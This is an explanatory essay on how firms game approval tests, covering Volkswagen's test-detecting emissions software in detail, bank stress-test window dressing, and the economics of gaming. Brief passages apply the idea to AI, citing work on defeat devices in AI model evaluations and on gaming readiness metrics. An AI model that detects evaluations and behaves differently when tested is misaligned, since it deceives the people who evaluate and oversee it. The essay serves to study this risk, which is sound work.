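# How regulated firms game approval tests, and whether AI developers would do the same

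## What an approval test measures and when gaming it pays

In many regulated industries, firms face approval tests, which are measurements that decide whether a firm may sell a product, operate or escape a restriction. A carmaker, for example, has to show that a new model's exhaust gases stay under a legal limit, and a large bank has to show that it holds enough capital to survive a recession. Firms have sometimes passed such tests with products or balance sheets that did worse in ordinary use than the results implied, some by breaking the law and others while keeping to the letter of the rules. Their record is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some people propose holding back powerful AI capabilities until a measurement shows that wider access is safe.

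### The parts of a test

An approval test has a stated criterion, a set of fixed conditions, and an inference from the result to ordinary use. The stated criterion is what the test measures and the pass mark, such as a limit on milligrams of a pollutant per kilometre. The fixed conditions specify how to measure it. For a car, they include a range of temperatures and a speed schedule that the car follows on rollers in a laboratory. The inference is that a car that stays under the limit on the rollers will also keep its emissions acceptable on the road, which is what the regulator cares about. Nobody has checked this for the car in question when it is approved.

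A product can meet a test's stated criterion and still defeat the test's purpose. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) takes this distinction from vehicle-emissions law and applies it to the evaluation of AI models. It uses φ-stated for the pass criterion and φ-intended for the property the evaluator wanted to measure.

Regulators have good reasons to fix the test conditions. If inspectors drove each new car on whatever road was nearest, a car tested on a cold hill might fail while an identical one passed on a warm plain. The maker would appeal, and buyers could not compare the two figures. Fixing the conditions also lets a second laboratory repeat the measurement, and lets firms know the requirements before they spend money on a design.

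But the firm's engineers also learn from the same schedule how fast the car will go at each second, how warm the engine will be and which loads will never occur. A bank that reports its position on the last day of each quarter knows the dates years ahead. In both cases the firm learns where good performance counts, and therefore where it doesn't. A regulator can withhold some conditions or vary them between tests, but this makes results harder to compare and leads to disputes.

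### What counts as gaming

Gaming means improving a test result by more than the real-world performance it stands for, whether or not the firm breaks a law. Suppose, for example, that a boiler emits 140 units both in the laboratory and in people's homes, and the limit is 100. The maker changes something, and the laboratory figure drops to 100. If emissions in homes also drop by 40, the maker has complied honestly, but if they drop by only 10, the other 30 units of the laboratory reduction are gaming.

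Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, a draft paper on European carbon rules for cars, define the amount of gaming as g = x − m, where x is a car's true fuel consumption and m is the figure on its label. A positive g means that the label understates consumption. The formula counts every gap between label and road consumption as gaming, even if no one created it deliberately. Reynaert and Sallee therefore look at how the gap changed over time. It was small and fairly stable before European governments tied regulation and taxes to the label figure, and it grew afterwards. That pattern is much better evidence of gaming than the gap alone.

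The gap alone proves little, because a badly designed test can mislead even when nobody games it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens. One is noise. If a regulator approves the products that score highest on an imperfect measure, some will have scored well by luck, and on average the approved products will do worse in use than their scores suggest. Another is a measure that works only within a limited range, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gaming belongs in a separate category, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial, where someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. Ferrara makes a similar distinction for AI, under which a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs has no defeat device, because no feature of the test triggers the change.

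If a gentle test reads 20 units too low for every boiler, the regulator can fix this by lowering the limit by 20. But gaming differs from firm to firm and tends to grow with the stakes, so no single correction will remove it.

A firm falsifies a result when it records a different number from the one it measured, or records a number without measuring anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades without improving what the pupils have learned. A rough way to tell falsification from gaming is to repeat the test on the same item under the same conditions. An auditor who did this would get the firm's number again if the firm had gamed the test, but not if it had falsified the result. Selective reporting is closest to the borderline, because each published figure is true but the omissions mislead.

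Gaming takes four forms, according to what the firm changes:

- It can change the product's behaviour during the test, by means of a defeat device, a mechanism that reduces a product's controls in conditions that occur in ordinary use but not in the test, as Volkswagen's diesel software did.
- It can change the timing, which in finance goes by the name of window dressing: a temporary change that makes a measurement on a known date look better than the usual state, as when a bank shrinks its balance sheet for the reporting day.
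- It can change the design, through test-cycle optimisation, which means designing or preparing a product for the test's narrow conditions so that the gain does not carry over to ordinary use.
- It can change the item or the results that the regulator sees, through specimen selection: submitting an unrepresentative or specially prepared example, or reporting only the favourable results.

One product can involve more than one of these. Reynaert and Sallee mention test cars fitted with special tyres that have very low rolling resistance, which is specimen selection. They also mention stop-start engines, which count as test-cycle optimisation because they save more fuel in the test than in real driving. The law treats the forms very differently. American and European vehicle-emissions rules both define the defeat device, and Ferrara points out that the term denotes a violation, but test-cycle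 optimisation often stays within the rules.

### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for why a measure becomes less reliable under pressure is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy, hoping to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had so far moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns were worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

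In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of how the phrase arose, Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The paper behind it had a narrower subject, Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971 (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*, the later book version). The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart.

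Strathern's sentence is much stronger than Goodhart's original statement. Goodhart said only that a statistical relationship tends to collapse under pressure, and he did not quantify how far or how fast. His remark doesn't imply that anyone cheats, or that a regulator with a target ends up worse off than one without. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote alongside Goodhart's, comes closer to describing gaming: the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

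Mathematicians have since worked out cases in which the collapse does harm and cases in which it does not. They treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy is distributed, above all on how often very large discrepancies occur. They call the law weak when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal.

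Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case. Suppose that real performance and the discrepancy follow independent bell curves, and that real performance has four times the variance. Then the products that pass a very high score threshold have an average real performance of about 0.8 times that threshold, however high it is. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and real performance among those that pass falls towards zero, so the score gradually becomes useless for ranking them, but selecting on it still brings better products. In their strong case, the discrepancy is occasionally enormous, and the enormous values go together with poor real performance. Raising the threshold then drives the average real performance of the products that pass towards its minimum.

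For approval tests, this suggests looking at how large a gap a firm can create between its test result and its product's real performance. A good score is still informative if preparation can shave only a few per cent off a result and products differ by much more than that, but it may mean very little if software can produce almost any result on demand. This is only a suggestion because firms that know the test can choose the gap, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's model has no adversary and they leave adversarial behaviour for later work.

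Goodhart also pointed out that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may hold off from acting when they notice somebody manipulating the figures.

### When gaming pays

The economics goes back to Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence as an ordinary choice, which a person makes when the expected benefit is greater than the benefit of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their psychology.

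For a firm that faces an approval test the comparison is short. The product passes either way, so in the simplest case the revenue is the same either way, and only the costs matter. Gaming pays when

cost of gaming + (probability of detection × penalty) < cost of real compliance.

In the formula, "detection" means that the regulator discovers the gaming and the firm pays for it, so a case that the regulator loses in court doesn't count. The penalty includes recalls and compensation as well as fines.

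Suppose, using invented figures, that for each unit sold, real compliance costs 300, gaming the test costs 10, and the penalty for gaming is 2,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of gaming is 10 + 200 = 210, which is 90 less than complying. With a 20% chance, it is 10 + 400 = 410, so complying is cheaper. The costs are equal at 14.5%, which is the 290 that gaming saves up front divided by the 2,000 penalty. If the rules permit the practice, there is no legal penalty, so gaming costs 10 whatever the chance of detection, and only the firm's reputation or scruples might deter it.

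In this arithmetic, doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of detection. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk are deterred more by the larger penalty, and people who like risk are deterred more by the higher chance of detection. He also noted that governments are tempted to combine a low chance of detection with a very high penalty, because inspectors and courts cost money. In the example, a 1% chance of detection would need a penalty above 29,000 per unit. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so raising the penalty beyond that amount adds no deterrence.

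Reynaert and Sallee treat gaming as a matter of degree, which is closer to what firms do. In their model, a carmaker's profit is its total margin on the cars it sells, minus a gaming cost h(g) and a penalty r(g), which both rise with the amount of gaming g. If buyers see through the label, gaming pays until a little more g would add as much to the cost and penalty as it would save in compliance across all the cars sold. If the label fools buyers, the firm has reason to game beyond that point. Reynaert and Sallee also assume that h(g) is a fixed sum, as it would be if engineers wrote software once, whereas real compliance adds to the cost of every car. The gaming cost per car therefore falls as sales rise. It might be 10 for one firm and 1 for a firm with ten times the sales, while compliance costs both firms 300 per car.

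The basic condition has no term for delay. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) shows how much that matters, drawing on thousands of internal documents from the chemical company DuPont. DuPont used a toxic and very persistent chemical, PFOA, to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had got into the drinking water of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it or invested in cutting the emissions, but they did neither and doubled production.

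Shapira and Zingales calculate that even for executives who correctly foresaw a $1 billion sanction, this could be the profitable choice if they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. Significant payments began only 33 years later, and a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of roughly 7% a year.

At that rate a ten-year delay halves the penalty in the invented example, from 2,000 to about 1,000:

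| Chance of detection | Cost of gaming, penalty at once | Cost of gaming, penalty after ten years | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 110 | 300 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 | 300 |
| 30% | 610 | 310 | 300 |

The break-even chance of detection rises from 14.5% to about 29%. A 20% chance was enough to deter the firm when the penalty was immediate, but it no longer is.

DuPont polluted under a law that relied on chemical companies to report damaging information about their own products, which is different from gaming an approval test. Shapira and Zingales show that a string of unlikely events led to DuPont being held to account, but they cannot show how likely the executives thought that outcome was. They also studied only one company, which they picked because standard theories make a rich firm with a good reputation the least likely offender. The case is therefore decent evidence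 that the expected gains from misconduct can exceed the expected costs at such a firm for decades, but not evidence of how often they do.

A firm's incentive to game also depends on its rivals. If every competitor games, the honest firm carries a cost of 300 per unit that the others avoid, and has to charge more or earn less. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, a binding carbon rule tripled both the gain to a firm that games alone and the loss to a firm that stays honest while the others game. Customers may not discourage gaming under a rule, because it holds down the price of the car and they can come out ahead even when it has deceived them. Without a rule, buyers who discover that a label misled them can buy elsewhere, and the fear of this can keep firms honest. These results come from a model of demand in a preliminary draft, but they cast doubt on the idea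 that regulators can rely on reputation to prevent gaming.

Finally, employees make a firm's decisions, and they stand to gain and lose different things than the firm does. A manager whose bonus depends on launching this year collects it at once, while a fine ten years later falls on whoever holds the shares by then. By the time news about PFOA began to surface, the people who had mattered at DuPont in the 1980s had died or retired, or they went unmentioned in the press coverage. Conversely, an engineer who risks prison may refuse to do something that would be very profitable for the company. Becker's model has a catch-all term that includes a person's willingness to break the law at all, and some firms will comply at a loss because the people in charge think they should.

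### Restricting AI first and relaxing later

The same questions arise for AI because of proposals to restrict some capabilities at first and relax the restriction once defences are ready. These capabilities help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps the software's owners repair them and criminals exploit them. Access might at first be limited to people who work on defence. Relaxation here means letting more people use or obtain the capability, from opening a paid service to more customers to publishing the model's trained parameters for anyone to run and alter. A developer can later withdraw a service but cannot recall published parameters.

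Somebody then has to decide when defences are ready, and a natural way is to pick a readiness metric, a number meant to show that society can cope with the capability. An obvious candidate is the share of known software flaws that have a repair. Once a threshold on that number triggers the relaxation, the metric works as an approval test, because it has a stated criterion and is used to infer the safety of the wider world. Unlike a car test, it measures the state of other people's defences rather than the developer's own product. But a developer that wants to sell the capability, or a group that wants the parameters published, still gains when the number goes up. The share rises when engineers repair more known flaws, and also when fewer unrepaired flaws are added to the list.

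## Software that recognised the emissions test: Volkswagen

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that ran their pollution controls fully during an official emissions test and cut them back on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves cars for sale in America, counts about 590,000 of these cars in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help to form smog.

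The Volkswagen case left good evidence of intent, which is rare when firms game tests. Volkswagen admitted the main facts when it pleaded guilty, and security researchers later reverse-engineered the software.

### What the law forbids

American law defines a defeat device in two steps. It starts from the "auxiliary emission control device", which is any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another parameter in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission control system. Modern cars need such devices, and most are legal. One becomes a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" under conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

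- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The car needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles, to stop them losing speed or power on a call.

*Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) compares this text with the European Union's 2007 regulation and finds the wording nearly identical. The European version has no exception for emergency vehicles. Its exception for protective devices covers damage to the engine and also requires that the device be needed for the vehicle's safe operation.

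The US and Europe differed much more in enforcement. A carmaker applying to the EPA had to list every auxiliary device, justify each one and explain why it was not a defeat device, and the EPA could refuse approval. Civil penalties could reach $37,500 per vehicle. The European rules, as they stood in early 2016, had no procedure for disclosing such devices and did not make any authority responsible for reviewing them. They left penalties to the member states, and by January 2016 only 18 of the 28 had given the European Commission any information about theirs.

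Neither definition mentions intent or requires the device to recognise a test. Volkswagen's software did recognise tests, which makes it easier to classify than other devices.

### Why Volkswagen wanted one

Diesel engines produce more NOx and soot than petrol engines, and every way of reducing the NOx has a drawback for the owner or the maker. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes three. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but makes more soot, and the soot wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the company had to make it last 120,000.

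A NOx trap stores the gases in a catalyst for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to burn a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clean the trap, which uses extra fuel and produces more soot. The third method, selective catalytic reduction, sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. It works better than the trap, but the urea tank needs regular refilling.

The American limit was 43.5 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, compared with 180 in Europe at the time. Exhaust gas recirculation alone was usually enough to meet the European limit, as Muncrief and colleagues explain, but a diesel for the American market also needed a NOx trap or urea injection.

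In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a new two-litre diesel engine for the American market. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, supervisors realised they could not build an engine that would both meet the new limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers borrowed the idea of dual-mode software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it for the American project.

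That autumn several engineers, the people who understood the software best, took their objections to the head of engine development. In November he decided to go ahead and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. His successor also overruled objections, approving the project again after a contentious meeting in October 2007. Both managers had a sales target to meet.

Audi's larger three-litre engine had its own defeat device, which injected less urea on the road than in the test. The car could then have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer service intervals, all of which the company considered important for sales. Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers whose road tests began the affair, adds in the slides *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that Volkswagen wanted a diesel that would appeal to buyers spending less than $35,000 and would not need warranty repairs.

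### How the software ruled out a test

In the laboratory, a car follows the test's speed schedule on rollers called a dynamometer. The main American schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres, with frequent stops and an average speed of 34 kilometres an hour.

Contag and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's cars detected a test by studying the software of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. They also used the manufacturer's technical documentation, which car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked that the key parts matched the code.

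Everything depended on one signal, which the documentation calls the "customer-specific acoustic condition". A value of 1 meant a test and 0 meant normal driving. The software set the value in this way:

1. At start-up it checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were all between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any ordinary start satisfies these conditions. If one failed, the signal stayed at 0 for the trip.
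2. It then measured the distance driven and the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compared the distance with several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car on a particular test schedule could have covered by that moment, with some tolerance.
4. When the distance fell outside a pair, the software eliminated that schedule for the rest of the trip. Once it had eliminated them all, the signal dropped to 0.

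A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour on a motorway covers 10 kilometres in five minutes. At the average speed of the FTP-75 test, it would cover less than 3. A few minutes of ordinary driving could therefore be enough to rule out a test schedule. The signal could also drop to 0 under simpler conditions, for instance once a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point.

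Documents from 2005 and 2006 have the acoustic condition but no curves. Five pairs of curves appear in 2007, seven by early 2009 and ten in later versions. Several fit an official schedule very closely. The last three pairs were much looser, and one matched ten known schedules, so many ordinary trips would have stayed inside it. For these three, the software also checked the steering wheel. Nobody steers on a dynamometer, so the software ruled out the schedule if the wheel was more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second.

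The signal chose between two sets of engine settings. When it was 1, the software could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. The signal affected only one or two engine subsystems in 2005, but ten by March 2009. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen later told the American regulators that all three generations of its two-litre engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

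The software treats the car as under test unless it finds evidence otherwise. This suits a firm that wants to pass, because mistaking a gentle drive for a test only makes the car run cleanly for a while, with slightly more fuel use and wear. The opposite mistake would make the car fail in front of a regulator. Contag and colleagues point out that the detector does not have to be accurate as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving. This also makes such software fairly easy to write, since the engineers never had to identify a test positively.

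In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode and overstressing the exhaust system. According to the Department of Justice's statement of facts, they reversed the default, so that cars started in "street mode" and switched to "dyno mode" when the software recognised a test. This required more reliable test detection, so they activated the steering-wheel check, which a supervisor approved in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

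### How far the software spread, and who wrote it

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of curves and compares them with the official schedules. In their introduction, they report 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images, which are copies of the software for particular versions of the control unit. The totals differ slightly in their fuller account, where they report trying 963 images and completing the analysis for 924. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the 406. The rest contained the code, but with settings that rejected every trip.

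The images came from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from tuning enthusiasts, and one image may run in a few cars or in many, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of cars with a defeat device. The survey is better evidence of how long the practice lasted and how widely it spread. The affected images span eight years and more than a dozen models, including Audi, Seat and Skoda cars. The researchers also checked the effect on one subsystem, exhaust gas recirculation, and confirmed in 247 images that the signal changed the settings in use. They found the steering-wheel check in four Passat images from December 2014, when California was already investigating.

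Volkswagen bought the control unit from Bosch, which made the hardware and developed the software, while each carmaker set the numerical values for its own models. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code, and all the code they analysed appeared in documents under Bosch's copyright. They call this strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat device and Volkswagen enabled it. Another supplier, the engineering company IAV, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million for helping to design, test and implement the cheating software, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

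The shared control unit kept the cost of gaming low, because once it contained the function, the next model needed only new values.

### How a road test exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the tests that led to the discovery, though it was not looking for cheating. It knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to test diesels sold in America, where limits were stricter, to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. West Virginia University won the contract, which Thiruvengadam puts at $69,387.

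*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports exhaust measurements from three cars, taken with portable equipment as they drove. Thiruvengadam's slides identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both with urea injection. The team drove them on five California routes covering motorway, city and hill driving, and also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres to Washington State and back.

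| Car | NOx on the five routes, relative to the limit | Result on California's dynamometer |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times | Under the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times | Under the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below, except about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

The tests ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, but the road tests began with warm engines, so the Volkswagens should, if anything, have emitted less there than in the laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel with urea injection could stay within the limit in most kinds of driving. The same two Volkswagens had also passed at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, so the team had not simply borrowed two faulty cars.

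This did not prove that the cars had a defeat device. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, and Thiruvengadam says that the university found no defeat device and could not have found one by testing three cars. On the long trip, the Passat stayed under the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat ground. A car that does well on flat ground but badly on hills may just have a poor control system.

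It took CARB more than a year to get Volkswagen to admit what caused the anomaly. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the company set up a task force to deal with the regulators' questions. Thiruvengadam quotes an internal email from Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental compliance in America: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems, and during 2014 and early 2015 the company kept offering fixes that didn't address the real cause.

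CARB kept running its own tests and asking more specific questions. Regulators also threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next meeting that would have continued the concealment. At that meeting, on 19 August, an employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

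Volkswagen repeated this pattern with its three-litre engines. It denied having installed forbidden software when the EPA issued a second notice on 2 November, but on 19 November Audi conceded that one of its undisclosed devices met the American definition of a defeat device. By then, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees had deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered.

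### Why laboratory tests missed it

A laboratory test measures tailpipe emissions under published conditions, and those were the conditions in which Volkswagen's controls worked. Volkswagen had not falsified its figures, so any other laboratory running the same test would have got the same low result.

The obvious alternative was to compare emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road, which researchers had been doing for years. Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (2015) says that European Commission scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars exceeded the limits by up to 14 times on the road. But cars from so many makers did badly that a large gap did not single out Volkswagen, and the law required cars to pass only in the laboratory. Europe later made on-road testing part of approval.

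The EPA also relied on disclosure. Its application form required manufacturers to list auxiliary devices, and Volkswagen left out the software that recognised the test. The requirement made the omission easier to punish but gave the EPA no way to detect it.

### What it cost, and how long it took

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The settlements were larger than the penalties. Thiruvengadam's slides itemise them:

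| American settlement or penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two-litre cars: payments to consumers | $10 billion |
| Two-litre cars: pollution mitigation and zero-emission vehicles | $4.7 billion |
| Three-litre cars: first announced settlement | $1.25 billion |
| Payments to dealers | $1.2 billion |
| Criminal and civil penalties | $4.3 billion |

These add up to about $21.5 billion, or roughly $36,000 for each car sold in the United States, which is more than the $35,000 that Volkswagen hoped its buyers would not have to spend. By 2018, estimates of the worldwide cost had reached about 30 billion dollars or euros, depending on the account, or roughly $3,000 for each of the 11 million cars with similar software. The cars sold in the United States were about 5% of that total and accounted for around two-thirds of the cost.

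The difference matters for deterrence. Suppose that complying would have cost an extra $1,000 per car (an invented figure) and that cheating cost almost nothing. At the American price, cheating would have paid only if the chance of being caught was below about 3%. At the worldwide average, that threshold would have been about a third, and outside America alone it would have been higher still. This calculation understates the temptation because it assumes that an honest firm sells just as many cars, whereas Volkswagen's supervisors believed that a compliant diesel would not attract enough American buyers.

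Volkswagen's admission in September 2015 came almost nine years after the November 2006 meeting and between six and seven years after the first cars, of model year 2009. More than two of those years followed the university's road tests in the spring of 2013. The delay was much shorter than DuPont's 33 years, but long enough for several of the responsible managers to have left their posts.

Court cases over the scandal are still going on. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. In November 2026 *VW-Dieselskandal* (Brahmann, 2026) reported a new attempt at a fraud trial and described the question of responsibility as unsettled. Volkswagen's claim against Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, is also open again. According to MOZ's *Dieselskandal* in October 2026, he was to pay €4.1 million towards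 damage of about €300 million, but a German court ruled that the shareholders' approval of this deal was ineffective. The payment may be a serious matter for an individual, but it is just over 1% of the damage that the report attributes to him.

### Hard cases for the definition

General Motors had trouble with its Cadillacs stalling when the air conditioning was on. From 1991 to 1995 it fixed this by making the engine burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which also pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The official test at the time ran with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues recount that General Motors had to recall the cars and pay an $11 million fine.

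The change to the Cadillac was a defeat device because it made the emissions controls work less well when the air conditioning was on, which happens in normal driving but was not part of the test. It counted as one even though nothing in the car detected the test's speed schedule and General Motors had an engineering reason for the change, which was to prevent stalling. If the definition had depended on intent, the regulator would have had to prove that General Motors cared about the test and not only about the stalling.

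Fiat's 500X is closer to Volkswagen's case. Contag and colleagues found that its software had two schedules for cleaning the car's NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (the official approval of a vehicle) and "real driving" in the documentation. The European test of the time lasted about 20 minutes, and the homologation schedule could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, the car cleaned its trap less often, which saved fuel but increased NOx emissions.

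A week before a German environmental group alleged that the 500X exceeded the limits, Fiat Chrysler had declared that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer fits that description in a narrow sense, because it measures only time. That doesn't exempt it under the legal definition, since drivers often keep an engine running for more than 27 minutes. The EPA had already treated a timer as part of a defeat device in Volkswagen's three-litre cars. Muncrief and colleagues describe how that timer matched the length of the FTP-75 test. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published, and the labels in the documentation are the best evidence of what the two schedules were for.

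"Thermal windows" are harder to judge. Many diesel cars reduce exhaust gas recirculation when the outside air is cold or hot. Carmakers say this protects the engine because cold exhaust leaves deposits that clog the valves, a physically plausible explanation. But the European laboratory test ran at 20 to 30 °C, so a car that sensed only the temperature could have full emissions controls throughout the test and weak ones for much of a northern winter.

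Volkswagen had argued to a British parliamentary committee that recirculation was not part of the emission control system of its older European cars, which would have put it outside the ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading in December 2020. It also held that the protection exception covers sudden and exceptional damage to the engine, but not gradual clogging or ageing.

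In July 2022 the same court ruled on Volkswagen cars whose software allowed full exhaust recirculation only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The software came from the update meant to remove the original defeat device. The court held that temperatures outside that range are normal in Europe, so the software was itself a defeat device. A carmaker could justify such a device only if it prevented an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger people in the car, and only if no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. Even then, the exception would not cover software that reduced emissions controls for most of the year.

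Without limits of this kind, the exception could have made the rule meaningless, because stronger pollution controls nearly always add some wear. Under the court's test, national judges must still decide a technical question about each engine, and claimants can lose on it. In July 2026 a London court decided most of the defeat-device claims against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan in the carmakers' favour, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. The London court found limited breaches, and possible compensation for those is still under review.

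## Balance sheets adjusted before bank stress tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested, but banks know their test date in advance because their supervisor publishes it. Every two years, a stress test calculates how much capital each of the larger banks in the European Union would have left after a severe recession. The calculation starts from the bank's balance sheet on 31 December, and economists with access to supervisory records have found that some banks look safer on that day than in the months around it. Other banks seem to have changed the models that predict their losses rather than their assets, which a less predictable test date would not prevent.

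### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it never has to repay, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive a worse recession. Supervisors concentrate on the strictest category, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), and compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

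The denominator weights each asset by its risk. A loan to an ordinary company might count in full, while a safe government bond might not count at all.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs the EU-wide test together with the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors. Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025), in *Gaming the Test?*, describe the procedure, which in the 2023 round went like this:

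1. On 4 November 2022 the EBA published the method and the templates that banks would fill in.
2. Each bank's balance sheet on 31 December became the starting point.
3. On 31 January 2023 the EBA published a baseline and an adverse scenario, each covering three years. In the adverse one, EU output fell by 6%, unemployment rose by 6.1 percentage points, and share prices in advanced economies halved in the first year.
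4. Each bank used its own models to project its losses, its income and its CET1 ratio under both scenarios. It had to assume a static balance sheet, in which a similar loan replaces every loan that comes due.
5. Supervisors compared the projections with those of other banks and with their own models, in three rounds of about a month each. If a projection looked too optimistic, the bank had to justify it or make it more conservative.
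6. On 28 July the EBA published the results.

This test has no pass mark, but the result helps determine how much capital the ECB expects a bank to hold, through a figure called Pillar 2 guidance. A bank with a lower figure can pay more to its shareholders, so the test works as a loose approval test for dividends. In the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), banks projected losses of €628 billion from credit, market and operational risk under the adverse scenario, equal to 8.1 percentage points of their CET1 ratio.

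### Raising the ratio without new capital

A hypothetical bank has €12 billion of CET1 capital. It holds €70 billion of company loans and €30 billion of risky bonds, which count in full towards its risk-weighted assets, and some government bonds, which don't count at all. In mid-December it sells €10 billion of the risky bonds at book value and keeps the cash, and in January it buys them back. In the adverse scenario, every risky asset loses 5% of its value.

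| | Usual balance sheet | On 31 December, after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital | 12 | 12 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 | 90 |
| CET1 ratio at the start | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| Loss in the adverse scenario | 5 | 4.5 |
| Capital left | 7 | 7.5 |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 7.0% | 8.3% |

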